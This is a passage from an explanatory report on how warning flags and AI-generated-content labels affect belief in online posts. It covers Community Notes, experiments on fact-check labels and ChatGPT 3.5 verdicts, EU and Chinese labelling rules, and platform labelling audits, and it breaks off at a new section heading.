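X, formerly Twitter, relies on its users instead. Under its Community Notes system, contributors propose notes on misleading posts and rate each other's proposals. A note becomes public only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In its basic form, the algorithm predicts each rating as

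rating = *m* + *u* + *n* + *v* × *w*

where *m* is the average of all ratings, *u* is how generous the rater is, *n* is how helpful the note is to people in general, and *v* and *w* are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software chooses the values that best fit the actual ratings, and publishes the note if *n* is above a threshold, originally 0.40. If only one political side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for most of its high ratings and *n* stays low.

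This strict threshold should prevent many false alarms but also lead to more misses. Most proposed notes never appear. In July 2025, X began a trial in which AI programs could also write notes, with human contributors still rating them.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in January 2025 that it would replace outside fact-checkers with user notes modelled on X's, but only in the United States. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. The American fact-checking programme ended that April. Meta had limited the spread of posts that fact-checkers rated false, but it did not do this for posts with notes.

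Zuckerberg's argument resembles the cry-wolf effect, since it implies that people trust flags less after seeing ones they consider unfair. Most experiments have tested the simpler question of whether a correct flag works.

### The effect of correct flags

Martel and Rand (2023) reviewed earlier research in *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective* and concluded that flags reduce both belief in false posts and their spread. The size of the effect depends on the flag's design and the flagged content, but flags generally work across party lines.

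The same researchers then combined 21 of their experiments, with 14,133 American participants, in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (Martel and Rand, 2024). Participants saw a mix of true and false news posts, and a randomly chosen group saw warnings on most of the false ones. Each person judged between 12 and 36 headlines, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024). In 10 experiments, participants said whether they thought the headlines were accurate, and in the other 11 they said whether they would share them.

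Flags reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are relative reductions, so belief of 30% would fall to about 22%. Many people therefore still believed correctly flagged headlines.

Platform data also suggest that flags deter sharing. In *Fact-checking works*, Maldita.es cites Meta reports that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share a flagged post decided against it when they saw the warning (59% in Spain). But Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation, and the figures include no comparison group, so some users might also have changed their minds if Meta had only asked them to confirm.

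Zhang tested two types of Twitter warning on misinformation about immigration and found that neither directly affected how credible people thought the post was or whether they intended to share it. The result depended partly on whether the post conflicted with the reader's worldview.

The wording and apparent source of a flag may explain some of the differences between studies. *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* reports that "disputed" works less well than "rated false", and that a flag seems to work better immediately after the content than before or beside it. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, even an "AI-generated" label, which makes no claim about truth, modestly reduced belief in a post's claims. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) compared warnings credited to fact-checkers, other users, the platform and AI, and found that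 all four reduced trust in false posts. Earlier research cited in the paper found that flags from fact-checkers deterred sharing better than flags from the public or AI. That would count against Meta's change, but the paper describes the evidence on sources as mixed.

The protection may also be brief. In another experiment, participants saw the same false articles again two weeks later, without the warnings, and many now believed them. If a flag's effect fades this quickly, the flag needs to appear whenever the claim does, which gives people more chances to get used to it.

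### People who distrust fact-checkers

If trust in flags depended mainly on a person's opinion of fact-checkers, flags would do little for people who think fact-checkers are biased. Martel and Rand measured this opinion with eight questions, including how often people thought they could trust fact-checkers to check the news fairly. In a separate survey of 1,000 people, Republicans trusted fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and the gap was wider among people who knew more about the news or scored higher on analytic thinking.

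Even among the participants who most distrusted fact-checkers in the 21 experiments, flags reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%, about half and two-thirds of the average effects. In an earlier version of the analysis, in his thesis *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, Martel found that trust influenced the effect on belief, but no clear evidence that it influenced the effect on sharing.

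Martel and Rand suggest several reasons why people might heed warnings from fact-checkers they say they distrust. They may accept a verdict on one headline while remaining sceptical of fact-checkers in general, or believe that fact-checkers are competent but choose their targets unfairly. Some Republicans may express distrust mainly to show loyalty to their party. Others may worry that sharing something with a public warning on it would harm their reputation. A flag may also prompt people to look at a headline more carefully and notice for themselves that it is implausible.

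If the last explanation is right, a flag works partly by prompting people to cross-check, as an unreliable alarm did for volunteers who could inspect a container. A flag could then still be somewhat useful after people stopped trusting it. But the experiments measured opinions that people already held, often for political reasons. Distrust that comes from seeing flags proved wrong might have a larger effect, especially if the errors were obvious.

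### When unflagged posts seem true

The implied truth effect, which makes unflagged posts more believable, can arise even if readers reason correctly. Suppose that a reader thinks a post has a probability *p* of being true before seeing whether it has a flag. Suppose also that fact-checkers examine a share *c* of all posts, true and false alike, and never make a mistake. The probability that an unflagged post is true is then

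*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

which is the negative predictive value of a missing flag. If *p* is 0.5 and fact-checkers examine 75% of posts, the absence of a flag raises the probability to 0.8. If they examine only 5%, it rises to just 0.51. Some implied truth effect is therefore rational, but it should be tiny on a platform where readers know that fact-checkers examine very few posts.

*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) uses a more general version of this model that allows for mistakes by fact-checkers, and tests its predictions in two studies. In the first, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no flags, while the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the flag lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. The average rating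 rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a flag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These effects are small, perhaps because the flag was easy to overlook.

The second study used a red "FALSE" stamp across the picture. The researchers asked 1,568 people whether they would consider sharing each headline, and told them that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75% of the headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines.

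| Headline | Would share, no stamps | Would share, "FALSE" stamps only | Would share, "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped "FALSE" | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, no stamp | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, no stamp | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped "TRUE" | – | – | 46.0% |

With "FALSE" stamps only, a stamp reduced sharing of a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, while the lack of one increased it by 6.4. If *q* is the share of false headlines that carry a stamp, the stamps reduce the sharing of false headlines overall only when

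13.7*q* > 6.4(1 − *q*)

or when *q* is more than about 32%. Pennycook and colleagues likewise put the break-even point at about a third. They expect most real platforms to fall below it, because producing false stories is so much easier than checking them. Checking also takes time. A leaked email from 2017 indicated that Facebook took more than three days to add a "disputed" flag after fact-checkers had reached their verdict.

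But the break-even point is probably lower on a real platform. Participants believed that Snopes had checked three-quarters of the headlines, which gave them a good reason to trust those without a stamp. Few social media users would assume that fact-checkers look at so many posts. Even so, in the first study, 21.5% of participants who answered a question about the unflagged headlines thought that fact-checkers had verified them, although nobody had told them how many headlines had been checked.

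Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the implied truth effect, as the model predicted, because the lack of a stamp now clearly meant that a headline was unchecked. Only 16% of participants who saw both stamps thought fact-checkers had verified the unstamped headlines, compared with 38% of those who saw only "FALSE" stamps. But people also became less willing to share true headlines that nobody had checked. A platform that used both stamps would put accurate reports from small or new sources at a disadvantage, and its fact-checkers would have to spend time confirming true claims.

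Neither study supports the once-common fear that flags backfire by making people defend claims that suit their politics. In the second study, "FALSE" stamps reduced sharing of false headlines from 33.7% to 16.7% when the headlines favoured the participant's own party, and from 26.0% to 14.7% when they favoured the other party. However, every flag in both studies was correct, so neither tested how people respond to incorrect flags.

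### When the warning is wrong

A wrong flag can make people reject something true. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect, a term from research on eyewitness memory. In those studies, people who learned that an account of an event was unreliable also discarded its accurate parts.

One experiment applied the idea to political news. Its 434 American participants watched a four-minute video of short speeches by three members of Congress, then read a news article about the speeches. The article was accurate, partly false or too vague to help. Half of the participants then saw a warning that some of the article's information was inaccurate, whether or not it was. Finally, everyone answered 20 questions about the video.

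After an accurate article, the false warning reduced correct answers by 8 percentage points on one set of nine facts and by 5 points on the other 11. Only the first drop was statistically significant. When the article was partly false, and the warning therefore partly justified, memory for the accurate details fell by 4 points, which could easily have been due to chance. Even with a false warning, people who read the accurate article remembered more than people who read the vague one.

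Warnings did clearer damage to the article's reputation, making participants consider it less credible regardless of whether it was accurate, partly false or vague. This may be partly because the warning did not identify a particular claim. A flag that names the disputed claim gives readers less reason to doubt the rest of the article.

This is in a sense the reverse of the cry-wolf effect, because participants believed a false alarm. The experiment ended before they could learn that the warning was wrong and then see another one. If people rarely discover such mistakes, wrong flags may do harm mostly by misleading the people who believe them.

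Correct warnings can also make people doubt true information. Another team showed people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong two mock Facebook posts containing fact-checks, news coverage of misinformation or tips for spotting it. About 2,000 people in each place then rated three true and two false statements on a four-point scale. Most of the posts reduced belief in the false statements in the United States, and both kinds of fact-check did so in Poland. In both countries, many of the posts also reduced belief in the true statements. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant.

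Fact-checks did better than the other approaches. In the United States, a fact-check that emphasised who had made the false claim lowered belief in false statements by 0.35 points and in true ones by 0.11. One that focused on the claim itself lowered belief in false statements by 0.37 points and did not significantly lower belief in true ones. In Poland, it was the claim-focused version that significantly increased doubt about true statements, so the experiment does not show which wording is safer.

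Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how common false claims are. If a point of misplaced doubt does as much harm as a point of misplaced belief, the first American fact-check helps only when more than 23% of the claims people meet are false (0.11 / (0.11 + 0.35), using unrounded figures). The researchers argue that most people see far more true information than false. But all the effects had disappeared when they surveyed the American participants again a week later. The experiment also tested posts about misinformation, and such posts may create more general suspicion than a flag on a single post.

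### Flags from language models

Language models can assess far more claims than people can, which might reduce misses and delays, but they also make mistakes. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) tested how people respond to correct and incorrect verdicts from ChatGPT 3.5.

The 2,159 American participants judged 40 real political headlines, half of them true. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw no fact-checks, some always saw ChatGPT's answer, some could click to see it, and some saw checks written by people.

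ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines as false and the other two as uncertain. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, labeling three as true, four as false and 13 as uncertain. Its "false" verdicts were therefore correct in 18 of 22 cases, a PPV of 82%. But half of the headlines in the experiment were false. If only 5% were false and the model's error rates stayed the same, its PPV would be about 19%, so about four in five of its "false" verdicts would be wrong. This estimate rests on only 20 true headlines, but it shows how a model that catches most false claims could still produce mostly false alarms on a real platform.

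The next table compares participants who always saw ChatGPT's answers with those who saw no fact-checks.

| Headline | ChatGPT's verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief (percentage points) | Change in willingness to share (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | Not significant | +11.1 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | Not significant | Not significant |
| True | False | 4 | −12.8 | Not significant |
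| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.1 | +9.8 |
| False | False | 18 | Not significant | Not significant |

ChatGPT's wrong verdicts persuaded participants more clearly than its correct "false" verdicts did. Participants also became more willing to believe and share false headlines when ChatGPT gave an "unsure" verdict. They may have taken that verdict as a sign that the claim could well be true, but only two false headlines received it, so the result may partly reflect the subjects of those headlines. ChatGPT's answers did not significantly change how well people distinguished true headlines from false ones overall.

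Checks written by people improved this ability by 18 percentage points for belief and 9 for sharing. Almost all of the improvement came from greater acceptance of true headlines. The comparison somewhat favours the human checks, because they gave a clear and correct verdict on every headline, while ChatGPT's verdicts were often uncertain. DeVerna and colleagues also collected the human-check data about a year after the rest, at reviewers' request, so those participants were not part of the same randomisation.

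Letting people choose whether to see ChatGPT's answer did not help on average. About half the participants opened most of the answers, while the rest opened only a few. People who opened an answer were more likely to believe false headlines, even when ChatGPT had correctly called them false. DeVerna and colleagues suspect that many had already made up their minds and were looking for confirmation, or wanted to see whether the AI was wrong. This is a poor cross-check, since people did not let the evidence change their decision.

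The experiment used ChatGPT 3.5, which is now very old. DeVerna told PsyPost (*ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*) that the results might differ with other models or in a longer conversation. ChatGPT 3.5 probably had difficulty with recent news, and current models that can search the web should make fewer mistakes about it. Better models would produce fewer wrong flags, but each remaining error might be more persuasive if people come to expect the model to be right.

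*The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* (Conner-Simons) describes a more recent study that tested whether help from a chatbot has lasting benefits. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged pairs of headlines and images. Participants were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot helped them. But MIT News reports that AI can also make people worse at detecting it, and compares this to the way GPS has weakened people's navigation skills. This problem would come from relying too much on the chatbot, whereas the cry-wolf effect would lead people to rely on it too little.

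### Whether wrong flags weaken later ones

No experiment described here tests the cry-wolf effect. Martel and Rand, like Pennycook's group, flagged only false headlines, so participants had no wrong flags to learn from. The news-article experiment did include false warnings, but each participant saw at most one. DeVerna's participants saw 40 headlines, including four true ones wrongly judged "false", but the paper describes no feedback on these errors and does not report whether later verdicts lost influence. Participants were unlikely to notice a mistake unless they already knew the story.

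A direct test of the cry-wolf effect would vary the share of flags that are wrong, as LeClerc and Joslyn did with advice about icy roads. Every group would see the same number of flags, to separate the effect of errors from habituation. Only some participants would learn after each headline whether the flag had been right. All of them would then judge the same new, correctly flagged headlines. If trust fell only among those who received feedback, it would show that wrong flags weaken later ones only when people learn of the errors. The experiment should also include errors that favour each political party, because a few mistakes against one side might reduce trust more than a larger number spread evenly.

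## Labels that say content was made with AI

Unlike a fact-check flag, an AI label concerns only where content came from. A generated picture can illustrate an accurate news story, so a correct AI label can still mislead readers who take it to mean that the post is false. A post without a label can also be false, such as a genuine photograph with a false caption.

The positive predictive value (PPV) of an AI label depends on what readers use it for. Suppose a platform labels 1,000 images, all AI-generated, and 100 of them illustrate false claims. The label's PPV is 1 as a sign of AI origin but 0.1 as a sign of falsehood. Readers who use it to spot falsehoods will find it wrong nine times in ten and may start to ignore it, even though the platform labeled every image correctly.

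### What triggers a label

Many labels depend on creators to declare their use of AI when they upload a post. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues point out in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026) that creators may lie, forget or not know where an image came from.

Platforms can also read metadata, the information stored in a file alongside the picture. Under the C2PA standard, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an AI tool attaches a signed record of how it produced the image and of any later edits. The signature makes the record hard to forge. But a screenshot doesn't include the record, and social media platforms usually strip metadata from uploaded files.

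A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the image itself. Google's SynthID, for example, adds a pattern that people cannot see but software can detect. Such watermarks can survive minor edits, although researchers have found ways to remove them or fake them on other images.

When none of this evidence is available, a platform can use a detector, which is software that looks for traces AI models leave in images and scores how likely an image is to be AI-generated. Detectors often do worse on altered images and on images from new models.

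Missing declarations and metadata leave some AI-made content unlabeled, and people who want to deceive have the most reason to omit them. A detector can catch some of these cases, but it can also mislabel a real photograph as AI-made, especially if its threshold is low.

### Duties in the European Union and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, with four extra months for AI systems already on the market. According to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), companies that provide generative AI must now put machine-readable markings in everything their systems produce. People and organisations that use these systems ("deployers") must visibly disclose deepfakes. The act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear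 authentic or truthful.

The act exempts people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, which could cover a large share of those who post AI content on social media. The disclosure rule also applies to AI-generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. But *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) notes exceptions for human review, editorial control and editorial responsibility, so a newspaper whose editors check AI-written articles may not have to label them.

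The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 interpret "deepfake" broadly. The subject does not have to exist, as long as it plausibly could, and the creator does not have to intend to deceive. A realistic picture of an invented person in an ordinary street can qualify, but a picture of a dragon generally does not. Standard edits such as cropping and colour correction do not count as manipulation.

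A code of practice sets out how companies can comply. The second draft, from March 2026, generally required AI providers to use both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. It had two icons for visible labels, "AI generated" for content made entirely with AI and "AI modified" for human work partly altered with AI. Readers might also be able to open more information about which parts were altered, which could help them check what a label refers to, but not whether the post is true.

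The Digital Services Act of 2022 separately requires social media platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce "systemic risks", including risks to elections, public security and public health. The act lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not strictly require them. Commission guidelines on elections recommend clear labels that stay on a post when other users share it.

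China's rules, which date from September 2025, cover more content. *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports that the rules require both visible labels and metadata on all AI-generated text, audio, images and video, with penalties for removing a label or for labelling human work as AI-generated. The penalty for labelling human work discourages false alarms, but the duty to label all AI-generated content also puts correct labels on a lot of harmless material.

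### How often platforms label AI content

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested four platforms on 21 September 2026. They used ten popular AI tools to generate 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

Most of the misses were avoidable, because 15 of the 17 files contained signals of AI origin that freely available tools could find. TikTok, for example, labelled neither of the files from OpenAI's tools, although it says it checks for C2PA metadata. The platforms also removed most of the original signals from the files they hosted. An AI image downloaded from one platform and posted on another may therefore carry fewer signals for the second platform to detect.

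In an earlier test in 2026, the publication Indicator found labels on roughly half of test uploads to YouTube, a third of those to TikTok and 14% of those to Instagram. The later results are better, particularly for Instagram, but the two tests used different sets of AI tools.

Rijsbosch's group also collected 10,722 public posts in late August to find out what users see. They searched for 15 terms related to the risks in the Digital Services Act, such as "war" and "flood", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake".

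| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Posts labelled, risk terms | Posts labelled, AI terms | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 1% | 18% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 5% | 33% | 82% |

The researchers then examined 500 of the posts by hand, 400 of them from the risk-related searches. Among those 400, they found 43 deepfakes, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. With so few deepfakes, the true share with labels could plausibly be between about 20% and 47%. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views, so some widely viewed deepfakes lacked labels.

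The absence of a label is therefore weak evidence that a post is genuine. A post chosen at random from the 400 had an 11% chance of being a deepfake, compared with about 8% for a post without a label. Readers who treat unlabelled posts as checked are relying on a system that misses most deepfakes.

The audit provides less evidence about false alarms. Five posts had an AI label although the researchers saw no clear sign of AI in them. Rijsbosch and colleagues take this as a hint that they missed some sophisticated fakes, which is reasonable, since they counted a post as AI-generated only if they saw clear visual evidence. But some of the five could also be real images with a wrong label, and the researchers could not distinguish these from sophisticated fakes by eye.

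Besides labelling AI content, platforms can remove or demote it. Sekwenz examined the EU database in which platforms report their moderation decisions and found about 153 million entries for synthetic media up to April 2026. Around 130 million recorded the removal of content, 19 million its demotion, and 1.4 million a label. These figures suggest that labels are a minor part of the moderation that platforms report, but they cannot show how common labels are, because platforms choose what to report.

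### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Labels reduce belief in misleading AI images. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) compared labels about how an image was made with labels about whether it could mislead. In two experiments in late 2023, 7,579 Americans each saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. After a short unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

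In the first experiment, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. "False" lowered it by 0.23 SD and "Manipulated" by 0.27 SD, but only "Manipulated" had a clearly larger effect than "AI-generated". The second experiment separately varied whether the label said that AI had generated the image and whether it said that the image could mislead people. A label that said both lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

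The "AI-generated" label on its own had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post. In the first experiment, the other three labels all reduced sharing and liking. People may share an AI image because they find it funny, so learning where it came from would not necessarily stop them. Gamage and colleagues (2025) compared ten label designs with 911 participants and also found no effect on engagement. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, every design led people to believe that AI had generated or edited the content, but people trusted some designs more than others.

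Participants in the experiments by Wittenberg's group also said that the "AI-generated" label had at least somewhat helped them judge whether the content was true, although the label contained no information about that. Their inference happened to be right because every image in the study was misleading, but it would be wrong for an AI picture that illustrates a true story.

In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 mock posts, six with AI images and six with news photographs of real events, and asked whether each event had taken place. A control group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images, chosen at random, had a label headed either "AI-generated" or "Misleading".

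Both labels lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (roughly 0.27 SD). The wording made no detectable difference. Pawelczyk's team suggest that people treat any label as a general signal to be careful. Another possible reason is that the smaller text under "Misleading" also stated that the post contained AI-generated media, so both groups learned the same thing about its origin.

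Seeing labels also made people slightly more inclined to believe posts without them, by 0.019 on the same scale (0.057 SD), about a fifth of the direct effect. This resembles the implied truth effect of fact-checking flags. The increase was statistically significant for real photographs (0.024) but not for unlabelled AI images (0.011). More belief in real news photographs is a benefit, but the two increases did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not rule out a similar, harmful rise for unlabelled fakes.

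The main estimates allow a rough calculation of how many AI images a platform must label for the benefit to outweigh the harm. If *q* is the share of AI images with a label, labels lower belief in AI images overall when

0.091*q* > 0.019(1 − *q*)

or when *q* is more than about 17%. The 33% of deepfakes with labels in the platform audit is above this point. The calculation assumes that a missing label reassures people equally whatever the share of labelled images, whereas participants in the experiment saw labels on half of them. If users noticed that a platform labelled few AI images, a missing label should reassure them less.

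Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* that AI-generated videos can also still influence people after a warning. A person may trust the label and accept that a video is fake, yet still be swayed by what it showed, so a weak response to a label is not always a cry-wolf effect. Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise earlier studies of deepfake videos, which found that warnings raised people's scepticism of real and fake videos equally, because people could not tell them apart.

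### True and false posts with real and AI images

In the experiments by Wittenberg and Pawelczyk, an AI image was a good sign that something was false. Höltervennhoff and colleagues instead paired real and AI images equally often with true and false claims. In April 2025, they showed 24 mock social media posts, six for each combination, to 1,354 people, about half from the United States and half from the EU. For each post, participants answered a yes-or-no question about its main claim and rated their confidence.

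The researchers took the posts from fact-checking sites. They found too few true claims with AI images, so they rewrote the captions of some false posts to make them true. For example, one AI picture had circulated as a first look at Lady Gaga in the series *Wednesday*. They recaptioned it with the accurate news that she would appear in the series.

A control group saw no labels but knew that some images might be AI-generated. The other two groups learned that the platform added an "AI-generated" label to images that might be AI-generated. In one of these groups, every label was correct. In the other, four of the 12 real photographs had labels and four of the 12 AI images lacked them.

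| Post | Example of a claim | Labelled when all labels were correct | Labelled in the mislabelling group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, true claim | A former UN ambassador signed Israeli artillery shells | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Real photograph, false claim | A new animal species is taking over at Chernobyl | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| AI image, true claim | Lady Gaga will appear in *Wednesday* | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
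| AI image, false claim | A giant octopus was discovered off Bali | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

Höltervennhoff's group considered three ways labels might work. Labels might make people think harder about every post, or only about labelled posts. Either should lead to better judgements. Or people might take a label as a sign that a claim is false and its absence as a sign that the claim is true.

The results fit the last possibility best. The next table shows the accuracy that the researchers' regression model implies for a typical participant and post, so the percentages are approximate.

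| Post | Correct with no labels | Correct when all labels were right | Correct when a third of posts were mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, true claim | 35% | 37% | 35% |
| Real photograph, false claim | 72% | 68% | 69% |
| AI image, true claim | 45% | 37% | 42% |
| AI image, false claim | 84% | 88% | 84% |

The two label groups combined were better than the control group at rejecting false claims with AI images, but worse at accepting true claims with AI images and at rejecting false claims with real photographs. All three differences were statistically significant. There was no clear difference for true claims with real photographs.

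The benefit was small. Across all the false posts with AI images, participants correctly rejected 84.9% when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not, a reduction of about one error in six.

Overall, labels made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their average sensitivity, the signal-detection measure of this ability, was 0.41 with labels and 0.47 without. The difference was barely statistically significant and very small compared with the variation between individuals, but it does not support the hope that labels encourage people to think about whether a claim is true. Jonas Ricker, who co-led the study, adds in the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security's *AI Labels in Practice* that labels did not affect how confident people were in their judgements.

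Participants had no good reason to use the labels in this way, because half of the labelled posts and half of the unlabelled ones were true. Volunteers in one of Meyer's alarm experiments also kept responding to warnings that carried no information. On a real platform, though, AI images may well accompany false claims more often than real photographs do. Readers would then be right to be more suspicious of labelled posts, and the experiment would understate the benefit of labels because it used equal numbers of true and false posts.

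The drop in belief in true claims with AI images matters less for now because few news agencies illustrate their stories with realistic AI images, but it could matter more if the practice spreads. In a study by Altay and Gilardi, which Pawelczyk and colleagues describe, people also found accurate headlines less credible when labeled "AI-generated", partly because they assumed that AI had done all the work.

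The increased belief in false claims shown with real photographs is a more immediate concern, because people have long used real photographs out of context to spread falsehoods. Pawelczyk's experiment could not detect this problem, since all its real photographs showed events that had happened. Höltervennhoff's group explain this increase by suggesting that people may assume a platform would have labelled anything false, or that the labels may draw their attention to AI and away from older kinds of deception. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect for headlines, so it may be specific to images.

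### When a third of the posts are mislabelled

Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues held five online discussion groups with 18 people. Many said they would lose confidence in labels if they saw mistakes. Some would accept an occasional error, while one participant wanted "zero error". A few said they would lose trust sooner if the platform failed to label an obvious AI image, which suggests that they judge a labelling system by the cases they can check for themselves.

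Most survey participants in the two label groups also expected users to lose trust if they discovered mistakes, even rare ones. When asked which error was worse, 33.6% chose unlabelled AI images, 17.4% chose labels on human-made images, and 47.5% considered both equally bad. Yet 75.7% wanted AI labels on real platforms. The answers about trust are predictions of how "users" would react, and do not show that the participants themselves had stopped trusting the labels.

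The researchers conclude from participants' actual judgements that people kept relying on the labels despite the errors. When all the labels were correct, participants rejected more of the false claims with AI images than the mislabelling group did, but also more of the true ones. The mislabelling group saw fewer labels on AI images, so this difference is what one would expect if people followed the labels.

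But the same fact means that comparing the two groups can't show whether there was a cry-wolf effect. If participants in the mislabelling group had trusted labels fully, they would have judged the four labelled false posts with AI images correctly about 88% of the time, as in the other group. If a missing label had also reassured them as much as it did for false posts with real photographs, they would have judged the two unlabelled ones correctly roughly 80% of the time. Their average would then have been about 85%. If they had ignored the labels, it would have been about 84%, as in the control group. The actual figure was about 84%, but the experiment can't reliably detect a difference of one percentage point.

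A proper test of whether wrong labels on some posts weaken correct labels on others would use only the correctly labelled posts. If they do, correct labels on false AI images should have influenced participants in the mislabelling group less than participants who saw no errors. Each post was mislabelled equally often across participants, so the study's data should allow a fair comparison. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports one, so the question remains open.

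The participants also had little opportunity to discover the errors, because nobody told them which labels were wrong and many of the AI images looked realistic. In the mislabelling group, 72% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, and 52.8% said they had noticed labels on human-made ones. In the group with perfect labels, the figures were 67.3% and 48.9%, so actual errors raised them by only four or five percentage points. Participants may have been more inclined to say yes because the questions came straight after an explanation that labels can be wrong.

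These answers suggest that distrust of AI labels depends on more than accuracy. About half of the people who saw no false alarms believed they had seen some. A platform that reduced its error rate might therefore gain little trust unless users could learn that its labels were right. Surveys about tornado warnings found a similarly weak connection between actual and perceived false alarms, although those respondents underestimated the errors.

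### Correct labels on harmless content

An AI label can also be correct but useless. A label on an AI picture of a birthday cake gives most readers nothing to act on, like an accurate hospital alarm for a heart rhythm that needs no treatment. In discussion groups held by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, one participant did not care about labels on pictures of dogs, pies or cars but wanted them on pictures of politicians and world events. Still, most participants decided that platforms should label all AI images, because they could not agree on which ones needed labels.

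Labels are already common in some searches. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for risk-related terms, and on average 9% of the posts they found had a label. The share was higher among more recent posts. If the same percentage applied to the 400 posts they examined by hand, about 36 had labels. Of these, 14 were deepfakes, so roughly six in ten labels would have been on other content, such as obviously stylised pictures. The deepfakes were not all harmful either, because the EU definition includes realistic scenes that don't deceive anyone about anything important.

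This share is likely to grow if harmless AI content becomes more common. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 labelled images illustrated false claims. If the number of harmless AI images rose from 900 to 9,000 and the number illustrating false claims stayed at 100, the label's PPV as a sign of falsehood would fall from 10% to about 1%. The labels would be as accurate as before, but readers would have much less reason to let them affect what they believe.

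Warnings triggered by a topic have already appeared on a lot of benign content. Sekwenz cites an analysis of Covid-19 warning labels on TikTok, in which 37.3% of the videos examined had a warning even though their content was benign. Another 7.7% contained harmful or misleading information but had no warning.

There is little direct evidence on how people respond to AI labels after seeing hundreds of them. Wittenberg's group showed each participant a single post, so their experiments could not measure the effect of repetition, but they cite earlier research suggesting that labels have less effect over time and with repeated exposure. Participants in Pawelczyk's study saw three labels, and those in Höltervennhoff's saw 12 in a survey that typically took ten minutes. None of these experiments followed people over days or weeks, whereas Vance and colleagues did and found that attention to unchanging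 security warnings declined. The small, plain labels that platforms use seem at least as easy to overlook as those warnings. Some participants in Wittenberg's experiments admitted that they had not noticed the label at first, even though they saw only one post.

Labels could also lose their effect if people's view of AI changes. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suspect that some of the disbelief they observed comes from a dislike of AI content. As AI images become more ordinary, people may read and trust the label but no longer see it as a reason for doubt. This would be different from habituation or a cry-wolf effect. It could improve judgements of true posts, but it would also remove much of the protection that labels now give against false ones.

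Labelling only the AI content most likely to mislead would reduce the number of useless labels. But somebody would have to decide which content that is, and readers might trust the unlabelled AI images more. A platform could instead give all AI content a discreet notice and reserve a prominent label for realistic images of public figures or major events. Instagram and YouTube already put some labels only in a post's description. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend showing every AI label directly on the content, which would make each label harder to miss but add to the number that readers learn to ignore.

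## Real photographs and student essays wrongly flagged as AI-generated

Readers seldom find out that an AI label is wrong, but the person who made the work usually knows at once. A photographer may lose credibility if Instagram marks a real photograph as AI-made, and a student may face a disciplinary hearing if software wrongly attributes an essay to a chatbot. Both have good reason to complain, so platforms and universities hear about these false alarms. They hear less about AI work that goes undetected, because people who pass it off as their own keep quiet.

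### How minor edits triggered "Made with AI"

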